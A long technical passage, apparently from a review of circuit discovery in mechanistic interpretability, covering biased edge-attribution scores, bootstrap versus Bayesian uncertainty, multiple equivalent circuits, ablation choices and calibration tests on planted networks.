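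The image results are harder to interpret. On one set of difficult photographs, the full classifier was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%. A faithful circuit should reproduce the model's mistakes as well as its successes. Each circuit was also tested only on images of its own class, so a circuit that favoured that class on every image would score well.

### When the same wrong edge always wins

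A biased method makes the same mistake on every resample. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) gives an example where the integrated-gradient scores used in EAP-IG rank two edges in the wrong order. In the example, two branches add to an output while the input moves from its corrupted value to its clean value in three equal steps.

| Step | Change in branch 1 | Effect on the output per unit of branch 1 | Change in branch 2 | Effect on the output per unit of branch 2 |
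|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |

Branch 1 changes the output by 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 0.67, and branch 2 changes it by 1, so branch 2 matters more. But integrated gradients multiplies a branch's total change by its average effect per unit, which gives branch 1 a score of 5/3 × 2/3 = 1.11 and branch 2 a score of 3 × 1/3 = 1. If the circuit is limited to one edge, the method selects branch 1.

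Suppose an analyst has 100 prompts, and the two scores vary independently between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.1. The difference between the mean scores is 0.11, with a standard error of 0.014, so branch 1 is selected in practically every resample. Its inclusion frequency is 100%, and the mean Jaccard index is 1. Branch 1 is still the wrong answer, and adding prompts would make its selection more stable without correcting it.

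Wu and colleagues' own method, CEAP, multiplies the change at each step by the effect at that step and sums the results. This score is generally called conductance. The branches get scores of 0.67 and 1, which are their real effects. Wu and colleagues prove that when an output is a sum of separate branches, conductance always ranks the branches by how much patching each one would change the output, and that integrated gradients don't always. The proof doesn't cover components that interact, as in an OR gate.

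Wu and colleagues tested stability in four models, the largest being Pythia-2.8B. For each task, they drew four subsamples of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits. CEAP's Jaccard index was higher than EAP-IG's or about the same. The theorem concerns the ranking of edges, not their variance, so the evidence for greater stability comes from these experiments. They point out that a method could get a perfect index by returning the same circuit for every task. They ruled this out by checking that CEAP's circuits reproduced the models' behaviour, but found no consistent advantage over EAP-IG on that measure.

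An analyst can check approximate edge scores for this kind of bias by computing exact patching scores for the selected edges and a random sample of the rejected ones. At two forward passes per edge per prompt, checking 100 edges on 100 prompts takes 20,000 passes. If the approximate and exact scores rank the edges differently, resampling the approximate scores won't show how uncertain the circuit is.

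### When bootstrap frequencies approximate a posterior

Méloux and colleagues describe their set of bootstrapped circuits as a first approximation to a posterior distribution over graphs, which later work could formalise with Bayesian methods. The approximation is good for one kind of claim, that an edge's average effect m(e) exceeds a stated threshold.

With enough prompts, the mean scores in the resamples follow a roughly normal distribution. Its centre is the measured mean, and its standard deviation is the standard error. A Bayesian with a flat prior on m(e) would have nearly the same distribution as a posterior. Both therefore give

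Φ((measured mean − threshold) / standard error),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the measured mean is 0.011, the threshold is 0.010 and the standard error is 0.001, the bootstrap frequency and the posterior probability are both about 0.84. The agreement requires exact or at least unbiased scores, a fixed threshold and a prior that is weak compared with the data. The 0.84 is then the probability that the edge's average effect exceeds 0.010 on this distribution of prompts.

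The prompts also have to be independent. Suppose 1,000 prompts come equally from 10 templates, and an edge scores 0.03 on every prompt from four of the templates and 0 on the rest. Its mean score is 0.012, just above the threshold of 0.010. Resampling individual prompts barely changes the mix of templates, so the edge appears in nearly every circuit. If the claim is about templates in general, the analyst should resample whole templates instead. The edge then passes only when at least four of the 10 draws are templates where it scores 0.03, which happens 62% of the time.

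Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The prompt templates fell into two groups, with substantial overlap between circuits within each group and almost none across groups. In one case, running the circuit from one prompt on a prompt from another template, with all other edges held at their corrupted values, reversed the model's preference between singular and plural verbs. The paraphrase results of Méloux and colleagues look much more stable, possibly because they averaged scores over whole datasets before selecting a circuit.

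The fraction of resamples that contain an edge can differ from the posterior probability that the edge exists. In the earlier calculation with one possible edge from A to B, 100 runs gave a Bayes factor of about 20 in favour of the edge. With even prior odds, the posterior probability is 0.95. If an analyst resamples those runs and keeps the edge whenever the Bayes factor exceeds 1, the edge appears in about 87% of resamples. With the sparse prior of 0.002, the posterior probability is 0.04, but it exceeds 0.5 in about 19% of resamples. Both frequencies are less extreme than the corresponding probabilities because each resample adds sampling noise to an estimate that already contains some.

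This extra caution is useful when every candidate is wrong. In Yang and Zhu's coin example, 520 heads in 1,000 tosses gave odds of about 11 million to 1 between two equally bad theories. If an analyst resamples the tosses and picks the better-fitting theory each time, the same theory wins in only about 90% of resamples. The bootstrap uses the variation in the data, whereas the posterior uses the variation that the likelihood assumes.

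Analysts who want to use bootstrapped circuits as a distribution over graphs should keep the complete circuits, because the frequencies of individual edges don't show whether two edges replace each other or always appear together.

Resampling can also miss an alternative completely. Suppose components A and B always have the same activation and the same effect on the output, and the method keeps only one of them. Their scores tie in every resample. If the software breaks ties by list order and A comes first, A has an inclusion frequency of 100% and B has 0%. Reversing the list would swap the two frequencies. A Bayesian with equal priors would give each component a probability of one half, regardless of the order.

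## When several different graphs fit equally well

In that example, the graph is not identifiable. A million more prompts would leave the probability at one half, because A and B predict the same result on each one. More prompts can resolve uncertainty from sampling noise, since enough independent prompts will separate two graphs whose predictions differ even slightly.

### What the prior decides

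Suppose component C has 155 possible parents, as GPT-2 small's last MLP layer does. Among them are A, B and E, and on every prompt A is active exactly when B and E are both active. One candidate graph makes A the parent of C, with C copying A, while another makes B and E the parents, with C active when both are. The two graphs fit data from ordinary runs, without interventions, equally well.

Two defensible priors can weight the parent sets {A} and {B, E} very differently. A uniform prior over graphs gives them equal weight. Friedman and Koller's prior assigns the same total probability to each number of parents. It favours {A} by 77 to 1 because there are 77 times as many sets of two parents as of one.

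The table compares this pair with a second pair whose graphs differ slightly, with the log odds in favour of the better graph growing by 0.01 per prompt on average. The probabilities are calculated as if the two graphs in each pair were the only candidates.

| Independent prompts | Better of two distinguishable graphs, equal priors | {A}, uniform prior | {A}, Friedman and Koller's prior |
|---|---|---|---|
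| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.987 |
| 100 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.987 |
| 1,000 | 0.99995 | 0.50 | 0.987 |

A reader who saw only the 0.987 would think the data had nearly settled the question. An analyst can prevent this misreading by reporting the log Bayes factor between the leading graphs and checking whether it moves away from zero as the number of prompts grows.

That check fails when the edges have unknown strengths. Suppose A always equals B + E, and C is a multiple of that sum plus noise. The graph with A as C's only parent has one strength to estimate, while the graph with B and E as parents has two, so the odds in favour of A grow roughly as √n with n prompts. The posterior will become nearly certain of A even if C is really computed from B and E. The analyst should therefore also compare how well the two graphs fit at their best parameter values, where they remain tied.

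### Counting explanations in small networks

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough that they could test every candidate circuit. They trained multi-layer perceptrons to compute simple logical functions such as XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One XOR network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. They ran every possible circuit in this network with the rest of the network removed, and 85 circuits gave the correct output on every input. On average, they found 535.8 ways per circuit to interpret each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistently with its activations.

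They also took two candidate algorithms for XOR and searched for neurons that could correspond to each algorithm's intermediate steps. Both algorithms achieved perfect interchange intervention accuracy, and they found 159 ways in total to assign the intermediate steps to neurons.

The 85 circuits may represent fewer than 85 separate routes, since the count doesn't exclude circuits that contain a smaller perfect circuit. The result for the two algorithms is harder to dismiss because they compute XOR through different steps and both passed a causal test stricter than matching the output.

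As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, possibly because it left less spare capacity. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models might behave differently, but they also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

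### Different circuits in language models

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests whether circuits that look different also behave differently. In the main task, a Pythia model receives a random sequence of tokens, some filler, and then the start of the sequence again, and must produce the next token of the original sequence. The researchers ran ACDC on five models under five conditions (four bands of token frequency and a mixture), with three datasets per condition, which gave 75 circuits. Circuits from different bands had a mean Jaccard index of 0.37 to 0.76, depending on the model, which was only 0.01 to 0.03 lower than for circuits from the same band.

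To look for specialisation, the researchers started with the edges found in all five conditions and added those found in only one. Specialised edges should help mainly in their own condition, but the added edges improved accuracy in the other conditions by 81% to 97% as much. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy lost when using only the edges common to all five.

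A positive control showed that the tests could detect a real difference. The researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, copying from the prompt or recalling a memorised pairing, depending on the prompt's first token. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different components. Circuits for different rules had a Jaccard index of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated extractions of the same rule, and edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

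Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, argue against the idea that circuits for the same task share a common core of edges. They searched for circuits in GPT-2 by gradient descent, with a penalty for reusing edges from earlier circuits. On the indirect object task, they found one circuit of 1,158 edges and another of 1,289 that shared only 96, a Jaccard index of 0.041. With all other edges set to zero, each circuit scored the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. The circuits from 20 searches used 7,382 different edges in total, and only 11 of those were in every circuit.

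It is less clear that the full model uses both circuits. With only the edges outside the first circuit active, the model gave the right name just 46% of the time, even though those edges include 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289. Either the second circuit needs some of the 96 edges it shares with the first, or other edges interfere with it. If other edges interfere, the second circuit works only because the search switched them off.

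Their smallest circuit raises a similar doubt. It has three edges, which run from the input to the first MLP layer, then to head 10.7, then to the output, and it is right on 86.7% of prompts. But 10.7 is one of the heads that lower the right name's logit in the full model. The circuit probably succeeds because it keeps the input that determines what the head writes but removes the inputs that determine where it attends. The head then attends equally to every token and suppresses each name in proportion to how often it appears. The wrong name appears twice, so it is suppressed more than the right one. In the full model, the same head attends mainly to the right name and suppresses it, so the circuit gets the right answer through a different mechanism from the model's.

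### Testing every subset of twelve neurons

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked how much of a selected group of neurons is needed to change a model's answer. One question was who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. To answer Scar, the model has to work out that the main character is Simba. Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question of who the main character is, which made the model prefer Simba to Scar.

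Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of 12 neurons for up to 11 such questions in each of three models. Patching all 12 neurons changed the preferred answer in 28 cases. In 17 of these, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone. The counts were 3 of 10 for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B. The 12 neurons were selected partly for their individual effects, so the tests don't show whether there are alternatives elsewhere in the model.

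Disjoint subsets were common when the right answer led by less than 4 logits (13 of 15 cases) and less common otherwise (4 of 13). Yavuz chose that cutoff after seeing some of the data, but arithmetic predicts the pattern. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the lead by 1. If the lead is 4.5, any five neurons change the answer, and two groups of five need not overlap. If the lead is 7.5, changing the answer takes eight neurons, and any two groups of eight share at least four. The mechanism is the same in both cases, a sum of 12 equal effects. Real effects were also roughly additive, although a subset's effect was usually somewhat smaller than the sum of its neurons' separate effects.

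Scoring a circuit by accuracy alone has the same weakness. If 20 heads each add 0.2 to the logit difference, any one of them is enough to give the right name the higher logit, so 20 single-head circuits pass with no overlap. If a circuit must instead reproduce 90% of the full logit difference, it needs 18 heads, and any two such circuits have a Jaccard index of at least 0.8.

### When analysts choose different settings

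The studies so far compared circuits that met some standard of performance. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, compared the conclusions that different analysts might reach about GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. Mahale's motive was the EU AI Act, which requires technical documentation for high-risk systems. A circuit is poor evidence if a second competent analyst would file a contradictory one.

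Mahale preregistered the analysis and varied seven choices: the discovery method, the ablation, the corrupted prompts, the evaluation metric, the size threshold, the prompt wording and the random seed. Every option came from a published implementation. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a statement about whether early, middle or late layers dominated and whether the circuit was sparse, moderate or distributed. Of the 15,840 combinations of settings, 7,561 produced a statement, and 73.2% of pairs of statements disagreed (95% interval 72.5% to 73.8%). The most common statement, that the circuit was distributed and dominated by early layers, made up 41.1% of the total. The next most common, that it was sparse and dominated by late layers, made up 28.5%.

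Much of the disagreement comes from differences in circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. Comparing only circuits of equal size reduced the disagreement to 27.1%. Random circuits of the same sizes disagreed 38.2% of the time, so the discovered circuits carried some information about where the behaviour is.

Differences in size also explain much of the study's low median edge overlap of 4%. By the study's counts, one circuit was at least 25 times as large as the other in about 47% of pairs. The Jaccard index of such a pair can't exceed 0.04, even if the larger circuit contains every edge of the smaller one. The median therefore gives little information about how much circuits of similar size differ.

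The study covers one model and one task. Of the combinations, 52.3% dropped out because no circuit met the threshold. These losses were uneven, so one of the four metrics accounts for 52% of the surviving circuits. A seventh discovery method crashed on every attempt, so the results cover only six. Mahale had registered a replication on Pythia-160m but had not yet run it.

### How the ablation affects the score

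Whether two circuits fit equally well depends on how the researcher ablates the edges outside them. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) found that seemingly minor changes to the ablation can greatly change a circuit's faithfulness score. It concluded that the scores reflect the researcher's methods as well as the circuit.

The newer studies contain several examples:

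- In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, circuits in the four larger models kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy when the other edges carried values from corrupted prompts. When those edges carried average values instead, accuracy across the five models fell to between 0.14 and 0.68. With zeros, it fell nearly to chance in the larger models.
- Chen and colleagues ran ACDC on GPT-2 with the same cutoff and two ablations. The circuits had 353 edges on average with values from corrupted prompts, and 2,195 with zeros.
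- In a separate experiment on questions about capital cities, Yavuz set 12 neurons to zero and reduced the right answer's lead by 27%. Replacing their activations with those from other capital questions had almost no effect. The activations hardly varied between questions, so zeroing them probably removed a constant that the model relies on, not information about a particular city.

Researchers also choose whether to keep only the selected edges or every edge that leaves a selected component. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares the two for the edges found in all five conditions. Keeping only those edges gave an accuracy of 0.12 to 0.62, while keeping every edge from their source components gave 0.51 to 0.99. Anyone claiming that two circuits are equally good should therefore state the ablation and which edges stayed active.

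Using the same ablation wouldn't be enough to make analysts agree. In Mahale's study, it reduced disagreement only from 73.2% to 70.1%. Using the same metric had the largest effect of the seven choices, but disagreement was still 59.4%.

### One mechanism or several?

The studies seem to disagree about whether different circuits are versions of one mechanism, partly because they measured equivalence differently.

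| Study | Test of equivalence | Main result | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* | Same outputs, or perfect interchange interventions | Two algorithms fit one network | Whether large models behave the same way |
| *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* | Accuracy on prompts from other conditions | Gains 81–97% as large as in the original condition | Whether the intermediate steps match |
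| *All Circuits Lead to Rome* | Right name preferred, all other edges at zero | Two perfect circuits with an index of 0.041 | Whether the full model uses both |
| Yavuz | Change in the preferred answer after patching | Disjoint subsets in 17 of 28 cases | Whether the subsets are parts of one sum |
| Mahale | Right and wrong on the same prompts | Almost no agreement beyond chance | Whether the circuits are good enough to compare |

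Mahale presents the last result as evidence against a single mechanism. Two circuits agreed on 60.3% of prompts about whether the answer was right, but circuits can agree that often by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and the study's value was 0.015. However, accuracy was as low as 51% at some circuit sizes, about what guessing between two names would give. Two circuits whose outputs are random guesses will have a kappa near 0 whatever the model does. Such circuits describe the model poorly, so their low kappa isn't evidence that equally good descriptions involve different mechanisms. Kappa is more informative for accurate circuits. It was still below 0.05 where accuracy reached 95%, so even good circuits made their few errors on different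 prompts.

In the corresponding result from *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, pairs of circuits in the four larger models agreed on 78% to 93% of examples. This is close to the agreement expected if their errors were unrelated, which is about 79% to 92% given the circuits' average accuracy of 88% to 96%. The two studies are therefore consistent on this measure, and neither finds that circuits share their mistakes.

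The Pythia researchers also swapped internal states between frequency bands and found that the output followed the swapped state at least 94% of the time in the four larger models. But they did this in the full model, not in the circuits, and in most of the models the swap worked best close to the last layer. A state that late may already contain the answer, so swapping it gives little evidence of how the model computed it. The better evidence for one mechanism is that edges transferred between conditions but didn't in the positive control.

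Removing a circuit from the full model tests more directly whether the model has two complete, separate mechanisms. If it does, the second should still work when the first is gone. In the Pythia copying task, removing a circuit reduced accuracy to 0.44% or less in every case. In GPT-2, removing the first of the two circuits left accuracy at 46%, slightly worse than guessing. Neither result supports two separate mechanisms. The circuits more likely overlap in a few essential places, or work only when the rest of the model is switched off.

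*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reaches a similarly cautious conclusion. It finds direct evidence that the extraction is noisy and that several subgraphs do the same job, but says that only targeted ablation of several circuits could show that the model has multiple independent pathways. Mahale's study shows instead that an analyst's settings can determine the published conclusion even if the model has only one mechanism.

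### Reporting the whole class

When graphs tie, the most complete approach is to report every graph in the equivalence class. In the earlier example, this would show that C's parents are either A alone or B and E together, which a separate probability for each edge wouldn't show.

For most circuits, too many graphs fit equally well to list them all. An analyst can instead search for an alternative that overlaps as little as possible with the first circuit, as Chen and colleagues did, and publish both. Failing to find an alternative doesn't prove that the circuit is unique, because the search may have missed one. Any alternative has to pass the same tests as the original, including removal from the full model.

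### Merging equivalent graphs

If the differences between graphs don't matter for the claim, the analyst can add their probabilities and report the total. This makes the prior more important. Suppose nine graphs are versions of a copying mechanism and one describes a memorised lookup. A uniform prior over graphs gives copying a probability of 0.9 before any data, just because there are more ways to draw it. An analyst who considers the two mechanisms equally plausible should give each 0.5 and divide the copying share among its nine graphs.

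Merging also requires a test of whether two graphs describe the same mechanism. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose one for whole models that doesn't require a description of the mechanism. They create variants of each model by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave the mechanism intact. They then check whether a variant's internal representations are closer to those of its original model than to those of the other model. The score is 1 if this happens only half the time, meaning the models are indistinguishable, and 0 if it always happens.

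They calibrated the test on six hand-written algorithms for deciding whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10, with 100 transformers for each. Transformers with the same algorithm scored high against each other. Four of the algorithms sorted the numbers and two counted them. The average score was 0.01 between a sorting and a counting algorithm and 0.43 between different sorting algorithms, so whether to merge the sorting algorithms depends on how detailed the claim has to be. On the indirect object task, GPT-2 and Pythia models scored 0.13 against each other, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families.

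An analyst could apply the same test to two circuits by treating each as the model with all edges outside that circuit ablated. The result would depend on how those edges are ablated, and Sun and Toneva did not calibrate the test for that use.

### Adding interventions or requiring a closer match

More experiments can break some ties. In the example with C, a single run can separate the two graphs if the analyst patches A to be active and B and E to be inactive, because C will then be active only if it takes input from A. No ordinary prompt produces that combination, so the usual concerns about unnatural activations apply. If the available interventions can't block every other route, some of the tied graphs will remain indistinguishable, as with the limits on joint interventions discussed earlier.

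Requiring a circuit to reproduce more of the model's output can also shrink the class of equally good graphs. Chen and colleagues used Edge Pruning to find circuits for the indirect object task from different random starting points. The lowest index between any two circuits was 0.06 when the circuits only had to favour the right name, and 0.34 when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token. The stricter circuits may include edges that have nothing to do with choosing the name, so the agreement is greater partly because the circuits have to reproduce a broader behaviour.

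*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* suggests requiring a causal justification for every component that an explanation leaves out. According to the paper, preferring the simplest explanation would probably not be enough, because a completely different explanation might need only one more node.

### Narrowing the claim

An analyst can also limit their claims to what every graph in the class supports. Both graphs in the example imply that, on ordinary prompts, C is active exactly when B and E are. That is enough to predict C's behaviour, and *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* notes that some philosophers only require an explanation to help people predict or control a system. The paper compares the situation to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different entities but predict the same experimental results.

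A vaguer claim may still be rejected, though. Mahale proposes accepting a statement only if enough of the defensible analyses produce it, with 80% as the most lenient standard. Even in the coarsest version of the statements, which had only two possible values, the more common value reached only 72.9%.

The claim also has to be specific enough for its intended use. If someone wants to stop C from activating by cutting one edge, knowing that C follows B and E is not enough. Cutting the edge from A to C works if C copies A but does nothing if C gets its input directly from B and E, so they first need to run the intervention that distinguishes the two graphs.

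## Checking the probabilities and writing the report

A set of edge probabilities is calibrated if about 80% of the edges given a probability of 0.8 are real, about 30% of those given 0.3 are real, and so on. Researchers can check this on networks in which they planted the circuit themselves, but not on GPT-2 small, because nobody knows its true circuits for certain.

### Networks with a planted circuit

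*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) describes how to make such networks. A researcher writes a program in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. A compiler called Tracr turns the program into transformer weights, so the researcher knows which edges carry the computation. Compiled weights don't resemble trained ones, so the InterpBench benchmark adds a step that trains a new transformer to do the same computation along the same edges. This step often fails. When Tan and colleagues tried it on 30 more programs from the TracrBench collection, only eight gave usable networks.

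To test calibration, the analyst runs the whole pipeline on every planted network, groups the edges by stated probability, and calculates the share of each group that is real. For 100 independent edges at 0.8, the standard error of that share is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, so any share within two standard errors, from about 72% to 88%, is consistent with good calibration. Edges from the same network tend to share errors, so the analyst should compute the interval by resampling whole networks. The analyst should also remove duplicates, as Tan and colleagues did when they dropped 48 of InterpBench's 86 cases because their circuits were the same as those of eight others.

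An analyst can also use the same networks to test statements about whole graphs. If the analyst reports sets of graphs that each hold 90% of the probability, about 90% of the sets should contain the planted graph. Tan and colleagues kept 16 cases for their final test. If 11 or fewer of the 16 sets contained the planted graph, that would be good evidence of overconfidence. But a method whose sets contained it only 80% of the time would score that low in only one test out of five.

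Tan and colleagues didn't measure calibration. Their main score, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen real edge ranks above a randomly chosen false one. They trained a graph neural network on planted circuits to score the edges of new ones, and it reached a median AUROC of 0.946. But when they capped its circuits at the size of the planted one, a median of only 53% of the selected edges were real. The share was this low despite the high AUROC because real edges are rare. In a graph with 15 real edges and 247 false ones, an AUROC of 0.95 means that about 12 false edges rank above the average real one.

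AUROC depends only on the ranking, so halving every probability would leave it unchanged. The scores from this network are a good example of numbers between 0 and 1 that aren't probabilities. During training, the loss gives extra weight to real edges to make up for their rarity. If 5.7% of edges are real, as in the median test case, the weight is about 16.5, and the ideal score for an edge with probability p satisfies

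score / (1 − score) = 16.5 × p / (1 − p).

A score of 0.8 then corresponds to a probability of about 0.2.

Checking whether a set of edges reproduces the model's behaviour can't replace this test. Tan and colleagues found that Subnetwork Probing, which looks for a sparse set of edges that preserves the behaviour, matched the full model's behaviour much more closely than their own method did, but the two methods were about equally good at finding the planted edges.

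### Scores that reward overconfidence

Calibration alone isn't enough, because an analyst who gives every edge a probability of 0.057 could be perfectly calibrated without showing which edges are more likely to exist. The usual remedy is to add a score that measures distance from the true graph, but an analyst can do better on some of these scores by misreporting their beliefs.

Suppose the data support an edge with probability 0.3. A common score is the average number of wrong edges in graphs drawn from the posterior. A posterior that gives this edge the correct probability includes it in 30% of draws, so the expected number of errors is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. Always leaving the edge out gives only 0.3 expected errors, so the overconfident method gets the better score. The Brier score instead favors the correct probability. It is the squared difference between the stated probability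 and the outcome (1 if the edge is real, 0 if not), so lower is better. Its expected value is 0.21 for a stated probability of 0.3 and 0.30 for a stated probability of 0.

This helps explain the 2024 result of Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, in which exact posteriors scored worse than approximations to them. They point out that the usual scores compare the posterior with a single true graph and ignore other graphs that remain plausible when data are limited. The mismatch was worst when the exact posterior was spread over many graphs, which is when an analyst most needs a distribution. In some of their tests with little data, DiBS returned a graph with no edges. Scoring by the likelihood of new unpatched data is also flawed because it tends to favour graphs with more edges. The researchers suggest testing the posterior on a task with a clear right answer, such as predicting the effect of an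 intervention.

### Tests of a proposed circuit

A posterior can put 0.95 on a graph that describes the network badly, so the leading graph needs tests of its own. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, propose three strict ones:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model should each score higher than the other on about half the prompts. The circuit fails if the data show that its share of wins is outside 40% to 60%.
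- **Independence.** After ablation of the circuit, the rest of the network's score on a prompt should be unrelated to the full model's score on that prompt.
- **Minimality.** Removing any edge should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To see what irrelevant edges do, the researchers add random paths to the circuit and measure the effect of removing an edge from them.

The equivalence test uses only whether the circuit or the model scores higher on each prompt, not by how much. It fails a circuit that scores 0.001 below the model on every prompt but passes one that scores 5 too high on half the prompts and 5 too low on the rest. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that no failure was detected, which can easily happen with few prompts. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often these two tests miss a bad circuit.

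They applied the tests to six circuits:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled with Tracr | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence, small transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Naming a variable in Python documentation, small transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

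The later-year circuit could lose about half its edges, and the indirect object circuit about a fifth, without becoming less faithful. But both reproduced the model's behavior better than random circuits 90% of the model's size.

Shi and colleagues also compared the damage from ablating a circuit with that from ablating random circuits. For both GPT-2 circuits, ablating the circuit with corrupted activations did more damage than ablating the entire model in the same way. This did not happen when they ablated with zeros, and they concluded that ablation damage alone is not enough to judge a circuit.

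### Why planted circuits may be too easy

Only the planted circuits passed all three tests, which is a reason to expect trained models to be harder. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also notes existing concerns that results on synthetic benchmarks may not carry over.

Unlike ordinary transformers, the planted networks of Tan and colleagues have no normalisation layers, so each edge carries an exactly linear signal from one component to the next. In ordinary transformers, these layers rescale the signal by an amount that depends on the whole input. The planted networks are also small, with at most 1,520 edges in the final test, compared with about 32,000 in GPT-2 small.

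The calibration networks and the larger model also differ in how rare real edges are. Suppose a method is calibrated on networks where 5.7% of edges are real. When it gives an edge a probability of 0.8, the evidence must have multiplied the odds by about 66. If only 68 of the larger model's 32,000 edges are real, as in ACDC's circuit for the later-year task, the same evidence supports a probability of 0.12. The analyst therefore has to adjust the prior before using the method on the larger model.

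Analysts can make the test harder by building in the problems they expect, such as two components that are each sufficient on its own, a pair of effects that nearly cancel, or a common cause that the graph leaves out. If a method is overconfident on these test networks, analysts probably shouldn't trust it on a trained one. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software library, makes methods easier to compare by running thirteen circuit discovery algorithms in a common format.

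### Predicting new interventions

An analyst can test a posterior on a trained model by setting some interventions aside and predicting their results. The prediction should average over the graphs instead of relying on the most probable one. Dhir, Diaconu and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Interventional Distributions with Uncertain Causal Graphs through Meta-Learning*, write this average as

P(c | do(A = a), D) = Σ P(G | D) ∫ P(c | do(A = a), θ, G) P(θ | G, D) dθ,

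where θ again stands for the edge strengths and noise levels. They warn that using one graph leads to overconfidence, because graphs that fit the same observations can predict very different effects.

Suppose a graph with probability 0.7 predicts that ablating A will lower C by 2, and another with probability 0.3 predicts no change. Both predictions have a standard deviation of 0.3. The averaged prediction has two peaks, so the analyst should report both peaks and not just the mean drop of 1.4, which neither graph predicts. A standard score for a prediction is the logarithm of the probability density it assigned to the actual result.

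| Measured drop in C | Score of the leading graph | Score of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| 0.1 | −19.8 | −1.0 |

Averaging costs very little when the leading graph is right and saves a great deal when it is wrong.

The new interventions should differ in kind from those used to fit the posterior. If the analyst patched components one at a time, a good test is to patch pairs of them on prompts from new templates. This also tests the assumption of linear effects. Tan and colleagues define the interaction between two edges as

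interaction = effect of patching both − effect of patching one − effect of patching the other.

A linear model predicts zero interaction between two edges into the same component. A measured interaction clearly different from zero is evidence against every linear graph.

The analyst should also check whether 90% prediction intervals contain about 90% of the results.

### Running the pipeline on random networks

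An analysis may find an impressive structure in a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends repeating the analysis on networks with the same architecture but random weights. If T is the result of interest and B is the number of random networks, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks with a result at least as large as T) / (B + 1).

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. Testing 100 edges separately, with a correction for the number of tests, would take at least 1,999 random networks. The analyst needs fewer if they test a single statistic instead, such as the largest effect of any edge.

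In the paper's test on BERT, an older language model from Google, simple classifiers that read the model's activations could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance at every layer. But none of the layers did significantly better than the same layers in 100 randomly initialised copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies.

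Comparing against a random network tests whether training produced the structure in the causal graph. A high edge probability in the random network is not necessarily an error, because its components still feed into one another and so it has real edges too. The comparison's usefulness also depends on the statistic. For example, a normalised patching effect would divide by a number close to zero, because a random network has almost no preference between Mary and John.

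Other comparisons are narrower. Randomising one block of layers tests whether the result depends on what that block learned, and a partly trained checkpoint can show whether the structure was there earlier in training.

### Summarising the distribution

Suppose the evidence shows that A affects C but not whether B or D carries the signal. The graphs A → B → C and A → D → C each have a probability of 0.5, so each of the four edges has an inclusion probability of 0.5. A consensus graph that keeps only edges above 0.9 has no edges, yet the probability of a route from A to C is 1 because both graphs contain one.

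The edges of a route appear together, but an analyst who had only the edge probabilities might treat them as independent. The analyst would then wrongly calculate a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for each route and 1 − 0.75² ≈ 0.44 for at least one. Such dependence between edges can't arise when the posterior treats each component's parents independently, but it can when the analysis relies on total effects or the prior favours complete routes.

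| Summary | Result in this example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable graph | A tie | Can have a low probability itself |
| Edge inclusion probabilities | 0.5 for all four edges | Hide which edges go together |
| Smallest set of graphs with 90% of the probability | Both graphs | Can be too large to print |
| Central graph | A tie | Hides the alternatives |
| Probability of a claim | 1 for a route from A to C | Covers only the claims someone chose |

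The most probable graph can be unrepresentative. If one graph without a particular edge has a probability of 0.2, and ten graphs with the edge have 0.08 each, the most probable graph leaves out an edge whose probability is 0.8.

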